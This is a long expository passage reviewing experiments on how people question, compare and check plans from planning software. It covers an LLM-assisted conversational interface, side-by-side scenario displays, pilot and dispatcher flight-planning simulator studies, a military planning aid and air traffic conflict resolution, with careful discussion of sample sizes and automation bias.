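Fouilhé and colleagues used a larger version of the parent's afternoon problem, this time to compare two interfaces for asking questions. All 131 participants could ask about conflicts. Of these, 65 chose questions from a fixed menu and got answers in standard sentences, while the other 66 could type questions in their own words or click on suggested ones. For the second group, a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, turned each question into one of the six types from the factory interview, the planning software worked out the answer, and the language model put it into ordinary language.

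After a practice task, participants had 15 minutes for the main task, which had 19 goals and 224 conflict sets. They were paid £4.20 and could earn a bonus of up to £5. The goals were worth 37 points in total, and the best plan scored 27. It gave up six goals, including the parent's drink with friends, which was worth 3 points, the most for any goal. Someone who began by securing the most valuable goals, a common strategy in the earlier study, would have had to give up the drink to reach the best plan.

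| | Menu | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, out of 27 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Participants who found the best plan | 9 of 65 | 10 of 66 |
| Mean time | 14.0 minutes | 13.9 minutes |
| Questions per person | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The difference in scores was not significant. Scores varied widely within each group, with a standard deviation of over 4 points, so the results are compatible with anything from an advantage of about 1.2 points for the menu to an advantage of about 1.8 points for the conversation. Conversation is unlikely to help much on this task, but it may help a little.

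People in the conversation group asked half as many questions as those using the menu, but each question covered more. "Can I add any other goals?" made the software check every remaining goal, while someone using the menu had to ask about each goal separately. If each check counts as a request, the conversation group averaged 41.7 requests per person. Its members also rated the help significantly higher, but there was no clear evidence that they made better decisions. The same was true of the managers who tried the sales tool.

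Fouilhé and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen questions and found that the language model had correctly identified both the type and the goals in 91. Most of the errors were fairly harmless. The program asked for unnecessary clarification, or tried to answer from the conversation so far when it should have consulted the planning software. Participants then usually had to ask again.

The 91% figure may overstate how well the program interprets questions, because many of them were suggestions that another part of the same program had written. If these made up their typical share of the sample, about 62 of the 100 questions, and the program interpreted them all correctly, it interpreted only 29 of the other 38 correctly, or 76%. Fouilhé and colleagues also didn't measure whether the language model's final summarised answers were correct. A summary that left out one of several conflicts could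 mislead someone even if the program had interpreted their question correctly.

### Whether asking more leads to a better plan

In the conversation group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher. The correlation was 0.33, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. It was unlikely to be due to chance, but it accounts for only about 11% of the variation in scores. Fouilhé and colleagues take it as a sign that active users benefit most from the conversation.

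This result doesn't show that asking questions caused the higher scores, because participants decided for themselves how much to ask. Suppose half of them are patient, ask 15 questions and score 22, while the other half are impatient, ask 8 and score 19.6. The averages would be almost the same as the real ones, and people who asked more would score higher even if nobody used the answers. Doing well could also have made people more interested, so that they asked more.

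Two results give the researchers' reading some support. The correlation shrank only to 0.25 when they divided the number of questions by the number of rounds, so it doesn't arise just because some people played more rounds. The menu group showed no significant correlation, although patient people presumably ended up in both groups. But the number of questions means something different in the menu group, since a user there could ask dozens by clicking through the goals one after another, perhaps because she was stuck.

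An experiment could test whether asking more questions leads to better plans by randomly limiting some people to five questions and others to twenty. If the group allowed twenty found better plans in the same amount of time, patience could not explain the difference.

The experiment also can't measure how much the explanations helped, because every participant had them. Participants could have made progress without explanations by choosing goals, checking whether a plan existed and trying again. They scored 20.5 with the menu and 20.8 with the other version. If they would have scored 15 without explanations, both versions added more than 5 points, but if they would have scored 20.5, the menu added nothing.

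Fouilhé and colleagues did not include a group without explanations because the 2022 study had already found explanations better than none. That study used a smaller problem and allowed twice as much time, so the size of its benefit may not carry over. It also excluded participants who asked no questions. Fouilhé and colleagues excluded such participants from both groups, which is fairer, but their results therefore describe people who were willing to use the help.

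### Suggested questions

The conversation program suggested questions because lay users in the pilot had struggled to think of them, asking few and keeping to a narrow range. In the final version, the language model generated one to three questions from the goals in the current plan and the conversation so far, and the program showed them as buttons. In the conversation group, 61.7% of questions came from these buttons. Fouilhé and colleagues base this figure on 1,679 questions, about twice as many as 66 people asking 11.4 each would produce, so the count presumably covers more than the main task.

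A suggested question can teach people what the software can answer, and a good one can save them a lot of work. The favourite was whether the person could add any other goals while keeping the current ones. With a single click, they could then find every goal that could be added this way, which a beginner might easily overlook.

Someone who only adds goals never considers giving one up, which is also the weakness of the factory staff's "can" questions. A parent whose plan includes cooking and shopping would learn that she can't add anything and might stop there, even though replacing cooking with the match would score higher. On the larger problem, the same approach can leave a person stuck at a score far below 27.

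The researchers' instructions probably helped make this question popular. They gave the language model a list of question types, and one of their examples of a more complex question was which goals the user could add without creating new conflicts. With a different example, participants might have explored differently.

We don't know whether the suggestions improved or narrowed the search overall. The conversation group scored about the same as the menu group, but the two interfaces differed in many other ways. A fair test would give everyone the same conversation program and show the suggestions to a randomly chosen half. It would compare final scores as well as the variety of questions, since more varied questions are useful only if they lead to better plans.

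For oversight, the content of the suggestions matters as much as their effect on the score. The suggestions dealt with the goals on the list, and participants could not add new ones. Participants could see which goals each plan met, but not the detailed plans. There was no button for asking whether a neighbour could drive the children, and typing the question would not have helped, because the planning model allowed only the parent to drive.

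## Laboratory experiments on comparing alternatives side by side

A what-if question leaves a person with at least two plans to compare. Most software holds only one state at a time, such as one route on a map or one set of inputs in a form, so she has to do much of the comparing from memory. To compare three routes, a dispatcher has to make a change, note the result, undo the change and try the next one. If the traffic forecast changes halfway through, her notes are out of date and she has to start again.

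Lunzer and Hornbæk, in *Subjunctive Interfaces* (2008), proposed three principles for software that avoids this. The user should be able to:

- set up several independent scenarios that exist at the same time
- see them side by side
- change many of them with a single action

A scenario is a complete set of inputs and the result computed from them. The dispatcher could keep three routes on the screen and switch all of them from light to heavy traffic with one click.

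One example is a simulation of ants that leave a scent trail to food. If the user makes the scent spread faster and the trail breaks up, she can't tell from that simulation alone whether it would have broken up anyway. A second simulation with the old setting shows what would have happened without the change. Because the simulated ants behave partly at random, she might also want to run several copies with identical settings to see how much the results vary by chance.

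### Browsing census data

Lunzer and Hornbæk tested the principles with a browser for 828 records about businesses in Maryland. The user picked a county, an industry and a year, and the browser showed the number of employees, the payroll and the number of establishments. The simple version showed one record at a time, and the parallel version showed up to twelve.

In the first study, 20 people did nine tasks with each version. One task was to find the counties where the payroll for wholesale trade fell every year from 1993 to 1996.

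| | Simple version | Parallel version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 89% | 86% |
| Notes on paper, per task | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Clicks and key presses, per task | 34 | 22 |
| Time per task | 135 seconds | 138 seconds |
| People who preferred it | 2 | 18 |

People wrote less down, clicked less and reported a lower mental workload with the parallel version, but they didn't finish sooner. The small difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Participants rated the simple version as clearer but preferred the parallel one on every other satisfaction question.

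Many people lost time because they set up the wrong comparison. One task asked which of four counties had over 10,000 employees in at least three industries. An efficient method was to show all nine industries for one county, count the figures over 10,000, and then switch the whole display to the next county. Only two of the ten people who did this task with the parallel version started that way. Seven put the four counties side by side for one industry, so they had to keep a separate count for each county as they went through the industries. One of the seven did this from memory and was the fastest of all ten, but another gave up.

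A dispatcher who wants to know whether a route works in most kinds of weather needs to see that route under several forecasts. If the screen shows several routes under one forecast, she has to remember how each route did under the previous forecast.

For the second study, Lunzer and Hornbæk redesigned the parallel version and invited seven of the same people back for five sessions. Speed did not differ significantly between the versions in the first session. By the fifth, people took 79 seconds per task with the parallel version, 27% less than the 109 seconds they took with the simple one. Accuracy was again about the same.

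Practice probably explains much of this, since the redesign alone produced no clear advantage in the first session. The seven people had also volunteered to return, and those who liked the parallel version may have been more willing to return. Still, testing a planning tool in a single session with beginners could make a useful display look worthless.

The third study looked at how people used scenarios in harder, more open-ended work. Seven people from the first study each did 12 tasks while thinking aloud. One task was to find two cases in which the figures for 1993 and 1997 alone would be badly misleading about the years between.

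In about a third of the attempts, people weighed the clutter of showing more scenarios at once against the extra steps of showing fewer. One woman set up 12 scenarios, covering three counties in four years, but found them hard to take in and went back to a single year. Others wanted more than the maximum of 12. People rearranged the scenarios in 35% of attempts, for example so that the figures would rise from one position to the next if a county met the conditions. In a quarter of attempts, they looked at only a sample of the years or other values, and some checked the rest after finding a promising case.

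In nine cases, people had trouble telling which settings belonged to which result, and some changed the wrong scenario. On eight occasions, someone accidentally moved a scenario instead of copying it and lost the original settings. The study had no simple version for comparison, so it shows how people used scenarios but not how much the scenarios helped.

None of these tasks involved judging a machine's plan. Most had an answer that people could look up, each scenario had only three results, and nobody had to decide whether to trust a solver. When people compare plans side by side, they should still have less to remember and click less, and they should still need practice. The studies give no evidence that seeing plans side by side helps people choose better ones or notice more faults.

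### Editing pictures and searching an archive

Image editing is closer to planning, because the user has to produce something and choose the best version. Terry, Mynatt and colleagues, in *Variation in Element and Action* (2004), describe Parallel Pies, an addition to an image editor. While adjusting a setting such as brightness, the user can press a button to keep the result as a new version. The editor then divides the picture like a pie, with each slice showing a different version. The user can apply later changes to one version or all of them.

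Three expert users tried it for about an hour each, with no set goal. They liked it and thought it would suit work such as preparing photographs for print, where people often try several versions before one prints well. In an early design they couldn't always tell which slice matched which thumbnail or preview, so the researchers labeled each version with a letter wherever it appeared.

*Set-Based User Interaction* (Terry, 2005) reports controlled experiments. In the first, 24 people changed the colours of flower photographs to match a target picture, with five minutes for each. With Parallel Pies, they finished with an average of 3.6 versions to choose from, compared with 2.1 without it, but the versions they chose were no closer to the target.

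Ten of these people came back for a more open task, designing watch colour schemes to suggest each of the four seasons. This time they finished with an average of 5.9 versions with Parallel Pies and 3.4 without it, but four judges rated the schemes they chose with Parallel Pies as worse. Participants also reported less frustration but more mental demand when using it.

Terry thinks people spent too much time creating alternatives and too little improving one. The counts fit this explanation, since people went through nine or ten versions per task with or without Parallel Pies, so more branches meant fewer changes to each. Terry expects the disadvantage to disappear with practice. The census studies make that plausible, but he did not test it.

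People rarely used the button that changed every version of a picture at once. A dispatcher would probably have more use for such a button, because a new traffic forecast applies to every route, while versions of a picture may need different corrections.

Bron, van Gorp and colleagues found a similar pattern with a search tool for a television archive (*A Subjunctive Exploratory Search Interface to Support Media Studies Researchers*, 2012). They asked 36 researchers and students to explore how television represents migrants and then write a research question. Seventeen used an ordinary search page, and 19 used a page with two searches side by side and charts that compared the results.

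People with two panels ran a median of five searches, compared with three for people with one. Both groups bookmarked about the same number of programmes, but those with two panels chose a more varied set. Three experts found no apparent difference in the quality of the research questions, but they often disagreed with each other, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed. Of the 61 people who started, 23 did not finish. If the two-panel page put off more of the less confident searchers, the remaining groups were not quite comparable.

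In both Terry's and Bron's experiments, people with a parallel display looked at a wider range of options but didn't produce better work. Sukkerd's alternative robot routes improved people's judgements, possibly because each one was better than the proposed route on some measure and participants had a price for every measure. Collecting alternatives without knowing what would make one better than another may only make the choice harder.

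### Designing a display for comparing plans

These experiments and the earlier ones suggest some choices for a display of plans, although none of them tested the choices separately.

The practical limit in QuestVis was about a dozen scenarios. The census browser had a fixed limit of a dozen, and each of its scenarios had only three results. A plan contains much more, so showing two to four at a time seems a safer starting point. Sukkerd's participants saw at most three alternatives next to the proposed route, and a display for pilots, described in the next section, shows four routes.

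The choice of measures decides which plans look worth keeping. Suppose a dispatcher has these three:

| Plan | Cost | Expected delay | Risk of missing an urgent delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £400 | 30 minutes | 5% |
| B | £460 | 20 minutes | 2% |
| C | £430 | 35 minutes | 8% |

One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Plan A dominates plan C because it is cheaper, faster and less risky. Someone who cares only about these three measures has no reason to choose C, however much weight they give each one.

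Plan B costs £60 more than plan A but saves 10 minutes and lowers the risk of missing an urgent delivery by 3 percentage points. If a minute of delay costs the company £2 and a missed urgent delivery costs £1,000, B saves £20 + £30 = £50, which is less than its extra cost, so A is better. If a missed delivery costs £2,000, B saves £20 + £60 = £80 and is better. The software can calculate that the choice changes at about £1,333, but someone at the company has to say what a missed delivery costs.

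Removing dominated plans makes the display easier to read, but it relies on the measures being complete. Plan C might be the only one that avoids the closed bridge from the earlier example, or the only one that gets a driver home in time to collect her children. A plan can also look dominated because the solver stopped too early, which a lower bound can help reveal. It would be safer to collapse dominated plans, state which plan beats them, and let the user expand them again.

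Showing only the differences between plans saves space too. If two routes share 37 of their 40 stops, the dispatcher can concentrate on the other three. The first census browser similarly showed a single figure when every scenario had the same result, but this confused people, who expected one figure per scenario. The redesigned version repeated the figure. Lunzer and Hornbæk still prefer to show a shared input only once, as they did with the number of ants.

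Hiding what the plans share has a more serious drawback for oversight. If both routes cross the closed bridge, a display of differences won't show the bridge. Such a display helps someone choose between two plans, but she needs to see at least one plan in full to judge whether either is acceptable.

The software also has to match the parts of one plan with the parts of another. Suppose one route visits customers A, B, C, D and E in that order, and another visits A, X, B, C, D and E. A line-by-line comparison finds differences in five of six places, while matching by customer shows that the second route only adds X. Each plan should keep the same label or colour on the map, in the list and in the table of measures, since users of both the census browser and Parallel Pies sometimes lost track of which alternative was which. Colour alone isn't enough, since one participant in the third census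 study was colour-blind and managed only because each scenario also had a fixed position.

Rejected plans are also worth keeping. People with Parallel Pies often saved versions as backups, and in both of Terry's experiments they went back to earlier versions about three times as often as people without it. A dispatcher might reject plan B in the morning and want it back at noon, when an urgent order makes a missed delivery more expensive. By then the traffic forecast may have changed, so the software should recalculate B's delay and risk or mark the old figures as out of date.

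A user can also forget that she is seeing only part of the range. Terry tested another tool, Side Views, which showed a row of small previews for different values of a setting. Some users narrowed the range, worked on something else, and came back thinking they were seeing all the possibilities. A planning tool that shows four routes could mislead someone in the same way unless it also shows the limits on its search.

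### How quickly the answers come

People explore less when they have to wait, even briefly. In *The Effects of Interactive Latency on Exploratory Visual Analysis* (2014), Zhicheng Liu and Jeffrey Heer added half a second to each operation in a tool for exploring data. People then did less, covered less of the data and made observations at a lower rate. Those who began with the slower version still made fewer observations later, when the tool ran at full speed.

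Fast answers may also reduce the need for a parallel display. Side Views had no measurable effect on the quality of people's pictures. Terry suggests this was because a single preview updated so quickly that people could find a good value by moving the slider and watching the preview change.

Planners are usually slower than either of these tools, and showing scenarios side by side multiplies the wait. If a new forecast means re-solving 12 scenarios one after another, the update takes 48 seconds at 4 seconds per scenario, or 24 minutes at QUEST's speed of two minutes per scenario. QuestVis removed the wait by calculating the answers in advance, but this method covers only the scenarios that somebody prepared.

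The other way to save time is to accept a rough answer. Suppose a quick search takes 2 seconds and finds a route at most 5% longer than the shortest one, while an exact search takes a minute. The dispatcher runs the quick search on two options and gets 100 km for the first and 112 km for the second. The shortest route for the second option can't be less than 112 ÷ 1.05, or about 106.7 km, so the first option is better and she doesn't need the exact search. If the second figure is 103 km, the shortest route for that option could be between 98.1 and 103 km, and the exact search might reverse the order.

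She can therefore use quick searches to discard weak options and exact ones to decide between close rivals. With ten options, ten quick searches and two exact ones take 2 minutes 20 seconds, compared with 10 minutes for ten exact searches. This relies on the 5% guarantee, which many quick methods lack. Without it, she could discard a good option because the quick search happened to do badly on it.

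Software can also show a rough answer first and improve it while the person looks. Zgraggen, Galakatos and colleagues (2017) tested this with charts of large data sets in *How Progressive Visualizations Affect Exploratory Analysis*. People made discoveries about as quickly with charts that improved gradually as with charts that were exact from the start. They did worse when they had to wait for the finished chart.

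Updating results as the calculation continues may work less well for plans than for charts. The bars in a chart usually move a little, but a better route can visit the customers in a completely different order. A dispatcher who has just checked the first route would have to start again, or might approve the new one thinking she had already checked it. The software could avoid this by keeping the first route in place and showing the better one next to it, with the changes marked.

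## Simulator studies with pilots, dispatchers and air traffic controllers

A faulty planning model can give faulty answers to what-if questions, so a person can often catch a model error only by knowing something the model leaves out. Someone planning an afternoon for an invented family has no such knowledge, but pilots, airline dispatchers and air traffic controllers already know a lot about storms and traffic. In a simulator, researchers can see whether they use that knowledge when a computer proposes a poor plan.

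In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested flight-planning software with 30 airline pilots. The software treated weather forecasts as certain, so in one case it proposed flying between two severe thunderstorms.

### Three designs for changing a route

An airliner may have to leave its planned route because of a storm, a closed runway or a medical emergency. Layton and colleagues built a program for planning the new route. A map of the United States showed the aircraft, its route, the current weather and the forecast for an hour later. The pilot could keep up to four routes on the screen and compare their arrival times, distances and remaining fuel.

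The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown commercial aircraft for 9,300 hours on average. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three designs:

- Sketching: the pilot drew a route by clicking on navigation points, and the computer worked out the arrival time, the fuel and the best altitudes.
- Routes on request: the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and have the computer find the shortest route within them.
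- Automatic proposal: the pilot had both of these tools, and each case opened with a computed route that avoided all forecast turbulence and rain.

All three designs supported what-if questions. Pilots who could only sketch routes could find out how much fuel they would have left if they flew north of a storm instead of south. Those who could also request routes from the computer could ask where it would send them if they accepted light turbulence, which is a form of re-solving.

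Some pilots had tools at work that could do less than this program. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer account of the same experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, quotes a pilot who compared the program with the equipment on a 767. On the 767, he could enter a new destination and see the fuel and time, but he couldn't try out a whole route.

Each session lasted three hours, and training took up about half of that. All the pilots then worked through the same four cases in the same order while thinking aloud.

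### Two storms that the software handled well

In Case 1, a line of thunderstorms blocked a flight from the Portland area to Northbrook, near Chicago. All 30 pilots went north of it. Nine of the ten in each group with computed routes took exactly the route the computer suggested, but only two of the ten who sketched their own routes chose that one. Six of the other eight stayed farther from the storm.

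The pilots' spoken reasoning suggests why. At one navigation point, a pilot who was sketching had to choose whether to continue past the storm or turn south. He zoomed in to decide, and saw how close the southern leg came to the forecast storm. At this point, several pilots wondered what would happen if the storm moved farther than forecast. Of the 20 pilots with computed routes, 18 looked at the route on the national map and decided it was fine.

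Layton and colleagues had not predicted this difference. They admit that, like the pilots with computed routes, they had not thought enough about how uncertain the weather was. This mistake did no harm in Case 1 because both routes were reasonable. Sketching also had a drawback, because two pilots left the original route later than they could have and used more fuel.

Case 2 was a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, with another line of storms in the way. The southern end looked easier to get around, but it had headwinds and the northern side had tailwinds. Going south took about 8 minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Four of the ten pilots who sketched went south, compared with one of those who could request routes and none of those who were given an automatic proposal.

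Three of the pilots who sketched never opened the wind map. Seven of the ten who could request routes from the computer didn't open it either. But nine of those ten still went north, probably because the computer's route went that way and so made up for the skipped check.

### The route between two thunderstorms

Case 3 was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, with storms scattered over a large area. Some reached 43,000 feet, above the aircraft's 33,000-foot limit. The computer searched for a route without turbulence or rain and found one to the east that passed between two large, severe storms. Summer storms in Texas are known to be changeable, and these two could have grown together. The software did not account for this because it treated the forecast as correct.

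Pilots in the automatic group saw the eastern route at the start. Pilots in the on-request group got the same route if they asked for no turbulence and no rain. If they allowed a little of each, the computer found a better route to the west.

| | Sketching | Routes on request | Automatic proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Worked out routes in more than one direction | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

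The pilots in the automatic group explored the most and also chose the poor eastern route most often. Only one of them failed to work out a route in another direction, so at least three of the four who took the eastern route had worked out an alternative themselves.

One of these four compared the proposed route with the original before he looked at any weather. He then drew a route to the west, but saw that the forecast had moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet along the last third of that route, so he rejected it and accepted the proposal. Afterwards, he told the researchers that he would have preferred to go west.

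A pilot who could request routes from the computer was in a similar position. The computer had given him the eastern route, and his own western route had moderate turbulence near the end. He tried a higher altitude for that stretch to avoid the turbulence. After looking at the weather for some time, he chose the western route and said he might have to change it later.

Layton and colleagues found that several pilots in the automatic group reasoned like the first of these two. They rejected the western route because of a single drawback, saw no other option, and accepted the proposal by default. None of them appeared to question the forecast around the eastern route.

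The software made this unequal treatment more likely. It could display the turbulence on the western route but not the chance that the storms beside the eastern route would grow, because its planning model included turbulence but not storm growth. When two plans come from the same model, comparing them favours the one whose faults the model leaves out. Looking at more alternatives doesn't correct this unless the person adds the missing fault herself.

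Drawing the route by hand did not guarantee a good choice either. The one pilot in the sketching group who took the eastern route found it on his own, by picking at each navigation point the next leg that seemed farther from the nearest storm. He never compared the eastern and western routes as a whole, and in the interview afterwards he too said that west was clearly better. Another pilot who sketched flew east around all the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed.

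The pilots who took the eastern route should have rejected the software's proposal, and in that sense they relied on the software too much. Layton and colleagues object to "overreliance" as an explanation because these pilots did not accept the proposal blindly. I think the objection is right, and it matters for the remedy, because telling pilots to trust the computer less would not have given the first pilot the idea of trying a higher altitude.

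### How much ten pilots per design can show

The longer report says that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor route. The ratio is correct, but it compares only 4 of 10 pilots with 1 of 10. If the design made no difference, chance would still split five such pilots at least this unevenly between the two groups about 30% of the time. The 4 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%. Layton and colleagues report no significance test for the choice of route in Case 3, although they do for most of their other comparisons.

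The differences in Cases 1 and 2 are better established because each was statistically significant. It is therefore fairly certain that computed routes changed what the pilots chose, but much less certain that they led more pilots to choose the poor route.

The fixed order of the cases adds to the doubt. Before Case 3, pilots in the automatic group had seen two good proposals, which may have made them readier to accept the next one. They had also had two cases in which to learn the tools, which could have made them less ready to accept it. An experiment with the cases in random order could separate these effects. Still, an airline pilot would probably have seen hundreds of good routes before the first bad one, so the order used in the experiment may understate the problem.

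It also helps to look at Cases 2 and 3 together, because accepting the computer's route was right in one and wrong in the other:

| | Sketching | Routes on request | Automatic proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went north in Case 2 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Avoided the eastern route in Case 3 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Total | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

By this count, the designs did equally well. But the mistake in Case 2 wasted 8 minutes and some fuel, while the mistake in Case 3 could have put a passenger aircraft inside a thunderstorm. An airline that cares about rare, serious errors might reasonably prefer sketching, even though its pilots would waste fuel more often.

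The pilots were enthusiastic about all three designs. One wished he had the program at work and joked, "You'd have to kill guys to get them off of it." Their approval does not show which design is safer.

### Whether an early proposal narrows exploration

People might explore less when they see the machine's plan before they have thought about the problem, even if every tool remains available. Layton and colleagues expected this. They counted how many pilots worked out routes in more than one direction around the storms:

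| | Sketching | Routes on request | Automatic proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Case 2 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Case 3 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Case 4 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The pilots with routes on request and those with an automatic proposal had the same tools, and differed only in whether a computed route appeared without their asking. If an unrequested proposal narrowed exploration, fewer pilots in the automatic group should have explored. In Case 2 one fewer did, but in Case 3 far more did, 9 compared with 3. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time.

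One possible reason is that a doubtful proposal gives a pilot something to question. A pilot who has set his own limits and asked for a route may regard the answer as his own and not examine it further. The pilots with routes on request also tended to look at less weather information in Case 3. Only one of the ten checked the winds, compared with five in each of the other groups, though this tendency was not statistically significant.

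Many pilots who could request a route from the computer also did so early, before thinking much on their own. In Case 1, the clear divide was between pilots who could get a computed route and pilots who had to draw one. Drawing a route made pilots look closely at where it passed near the storm. Pilots with a computed route could skip that step, whether or not they had asked for the route. An early proposal may therefore do harm by changing what people examine, and counting the alternatives they try won't reveal that.

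Case 4 shows why pilots need to be able to make their own alternatives even when the computer's proposal is sound. A single storm near Dallas, on the way from Albuquerque to New Orleans, was moving slowly northeast. Going north was shorter, but pilots normally pass a storm on the upwind side, here the south. The southern route took 3 minutes longer and used 368 pounds more fuel, about 2%. Seventeen pilots went north, ten went south and three stayed on the original route at a higher altitude.

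Layton and colleagues say that nobody can settle objectively who was right. The pilots who went south thought that more distance from a storm that might grow was worth the extra fuel. The software looked for the shortest route within its limits on turbulence and rain, so it could not represent that preference. This is a mismatch of objectives, and the pilots could correct it because they could draw the southern route and see how much fuel it would use.

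### Dispatchers and military planners

*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, a NASA report, describes an identical experiment with 27 dispatchers, the airline staff who plan flights from the ground. In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, Philip Smith and colleagues (1997) draw on the experiments with both dispatchers and pilots. They call software brittle when it fails in situations its designers didn't foresee or chose to simplify.

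They report that a suggestion that comes early in a person's own work on a problem can significantly influence how that person assesses the situation and judges the alternatives, and that a poor suggestion can push people strongly towards a poor decision. Repeating the study with dispatchers makes it less likely that the effect was peculiar to the 30 pilots. But the dispatchers had the same software and the same cases, so the repeat gives little evidence about whether other storms or other faults would mislead people in the same way.

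In *Weasel*, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder looked for the effect among military planners and did not find it. Their program, Weasel, helps planners list what an enemy might do. The planner sets assumptions, such as whether the enemy will defend every approach, and the program lists all the arrangements of enemy units that fit. The planner can then change an assumption and see how the list changes.

The experiment had 18 participants from the US Army and Air Force, five of whom had at least six years of military experience. Each worked on three scenarios. In one, they saw Weasel's list before making their own. In another, they made their own list first and could then revise it. In the third, they made their own list and then had to choose between it and Weasel's. The researchers varied the order of the procedures and which scenario went with each, so practice could not explain the results, as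 it could in the study with pilots.

Two specialists scored the lists. Participants with less experience scored significantly higher with Weasel's help, while the experts' scores didn't change significantly. In one scenario, Weasel's list wrongly left out every arrangement in which the enemy covered all the approaches. Average scores didn't fall in this scenario, but some participants repeated the omission. Hayes and colleagues report three such participants in one place and five in another.

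Of the five people who copied the mistake, four had made their own list first and one had seen Weasel's list first. This is weak evidence that thinking first made people more likely to copy the mistake, because two of the three procedures began with the participant's own list. If the researchers spread the procedures evenly, 12 people made their own list first in this scenario and 6 saw Weasel's first. We would then expect about 3.3 of the five to have made their own list first even if the order made no difference, which is very close to the actual four.

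The experiment had too few people to rule out that seeing the machine's plan first does harm. It does show that thinking first is not reliable protection, since people copied the mistake even after making their own lists. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the kind of fault also matters. A planner can add to an incomplete list, but a pilot shown a single risky route is tempted to take it.

Layton and colleagues proposed a remedy that lies between these two cases. The computer would show the best route in each direction, for example one north and one south of a storm, so that the pilot would have to look at the weather to choose. It could also warn when a route came close to a developing storm. They did not test either idea, and they cautioned that people might fixate on the routes shown and miss a better one, or fail to notice that one of the routes shown was poor.

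### Trial planning in air traffic control

Pilots changing a route usually have a few minutes to think, while controllers have to keep many moving aircraft apart. In the airspace that US controllers manage between airports, two aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically (2,000 feet at some altitudes). A conflict is a pair of aircraft that will break this rule if nobody acts.

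Trial planning lets the controller test a change of flight path on the display before issuing it to the aircraft. Suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude, each flying at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. One is 80 miles west of the point where their paths cross and is flying east. The other is 84 miles south of it and is flying north. The distance between them after t minutes is:

d(t) = √[(80 − 8t)² + (84 − 8t)²]

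The distance is smallest after 10.25 minutes, when it is 2.8 miles, so there is a conflict. The controller wonders whether slowing the northbound aircraft to 456 knots would be enough. That changes the second 8t to 7.6t, and the smallest distance becomes 5.8 miles. She could also test a climb of 1,000 feet, or a turn. The software would check each option against every other aircraft nearby, since a climb might solve this conflict and create another.

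A trial plan simulates one change, so it doesn't need a solver, but it does depend on the aircraft flying as the model predicts. If the northbound aircraft slows only to 465 knots, the two pass 4.7 miles apart, which is too close. An experienced controller would probably leave more room than the display requires.

An air traffic controller also needs time to test her options. Suppose 20 aircraft produce ten conflicts an hour and she spends 40 seconds testing options for each, which takes under 7 minutes in total. Twenty aircraft make 190 possible pairs, and 60 aircraft make 1,770, more than nine times as many. If conflicts increase in proportion to pairs, 60 aircraft would require about 62 minutes of testing every hour.

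### Manual, interactive and automated solutions

In *Analysis of human and automated separation assurance at varying traffic levels*, Homola (2008) compared three ways of resolving conflicts at the traffic level of the time and at two and three times that level. In the manual condition, people worked out solutions with a trial-planning tool. In the interactive condition, they could also request a solution from an algorithm and change it. In the automated condition, the algorithm resolved the conflicts by itself.

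Heinz Erzberger developed the algorithm at NASA's Ames Research Center. It works rather like a controller who does trial planning very fast:

1. It identifies the type of conflict, such as two aircraft in level flight, and lists possible manoeuvres in order of preference.
2. It works out a rough flight path for each.
3. It turns the path at the top of the list into one that the aircraft can really fly, taking into account the atmosphere and the aircraft's performance.
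4. It checks that this path resolves the conflict without causing another one later.
5. If the path fails, the algorithm uses the failure as information and tries again with the next manoeuvre.

Because it stops at the first path that passes, a controller might still find a shorter one by trying something else.

Homola concludes that the automation significantly improved safety and efficiency, particularly at the higher traffic levels. It also significantly reduced workload, and participants generally found its solutions acceptable. These results are expected from the arithmetic above, because at three times the traffic a person working without the algorithm has no time to explore options.

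The result therefore supports automation where people can't keep up, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when a person has time to question a proposal. A simulator can also make an algorithm look better than it is if both use the same assumptions about aircraft speed and climb.

Advice that a controller has to check may save her less work than full automation, because checking a proposal takes some of the same steps as making one. Full automation avoids that work only because the algorithm acts without anyone checking its decisions.

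When studying oversight in a simulator, researchers can find out how a rejected solution would have gone, which they can't do in a control room or a web experiment. Homola recorded how often people changed the algorithm's solutions. The count alone doesn't show whether the changes were improvements, but a researcher can run the same traffic again with the original solution and compare the delays and the distances between aircraft. The flight-planning cases were less complete, because each one ended with the pilot's decision and he never saw how the storms developed.

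### Accepting advice and accepting it correctly

Companies that sell or buy planning software often want to know how much of its advice people take. Flyways, for example, suggests better routes to airline dispatchers, such as a slight change of path that would catch a better wind and save seven minutes. Alaska Airlines tried the program for six months from mid-2020, and its dispatchers accepted 32% of the suggestions, according to Aerospace America, the magazine of an American engineering society. The airline then signed a multi-year contract.

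As in the earlier example with 100 plans, we can't tell from the acceptance rate alone whether the dispatchers accepted the right suggestions. They judged well if only about a third of the suggestions were good and they mostly picked those, but badly if most were good. They may also have rejected some routes because of factors the program didn't account for. The contract suggests that the airline found the program worth paying for, but it isn't evidence of how well the dispatchers judged.

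The pilots' results show that a researcher can learn much more by knowing which proposals are poor. In the automatic group, all ten pilots accepted the computer's proposal in Case 2, where it was good, and four accepted it in Case 3, where it was poor. A researcher who knew only the average acceptance rate of 70% would have missed both this difference and the four serious mistakes.

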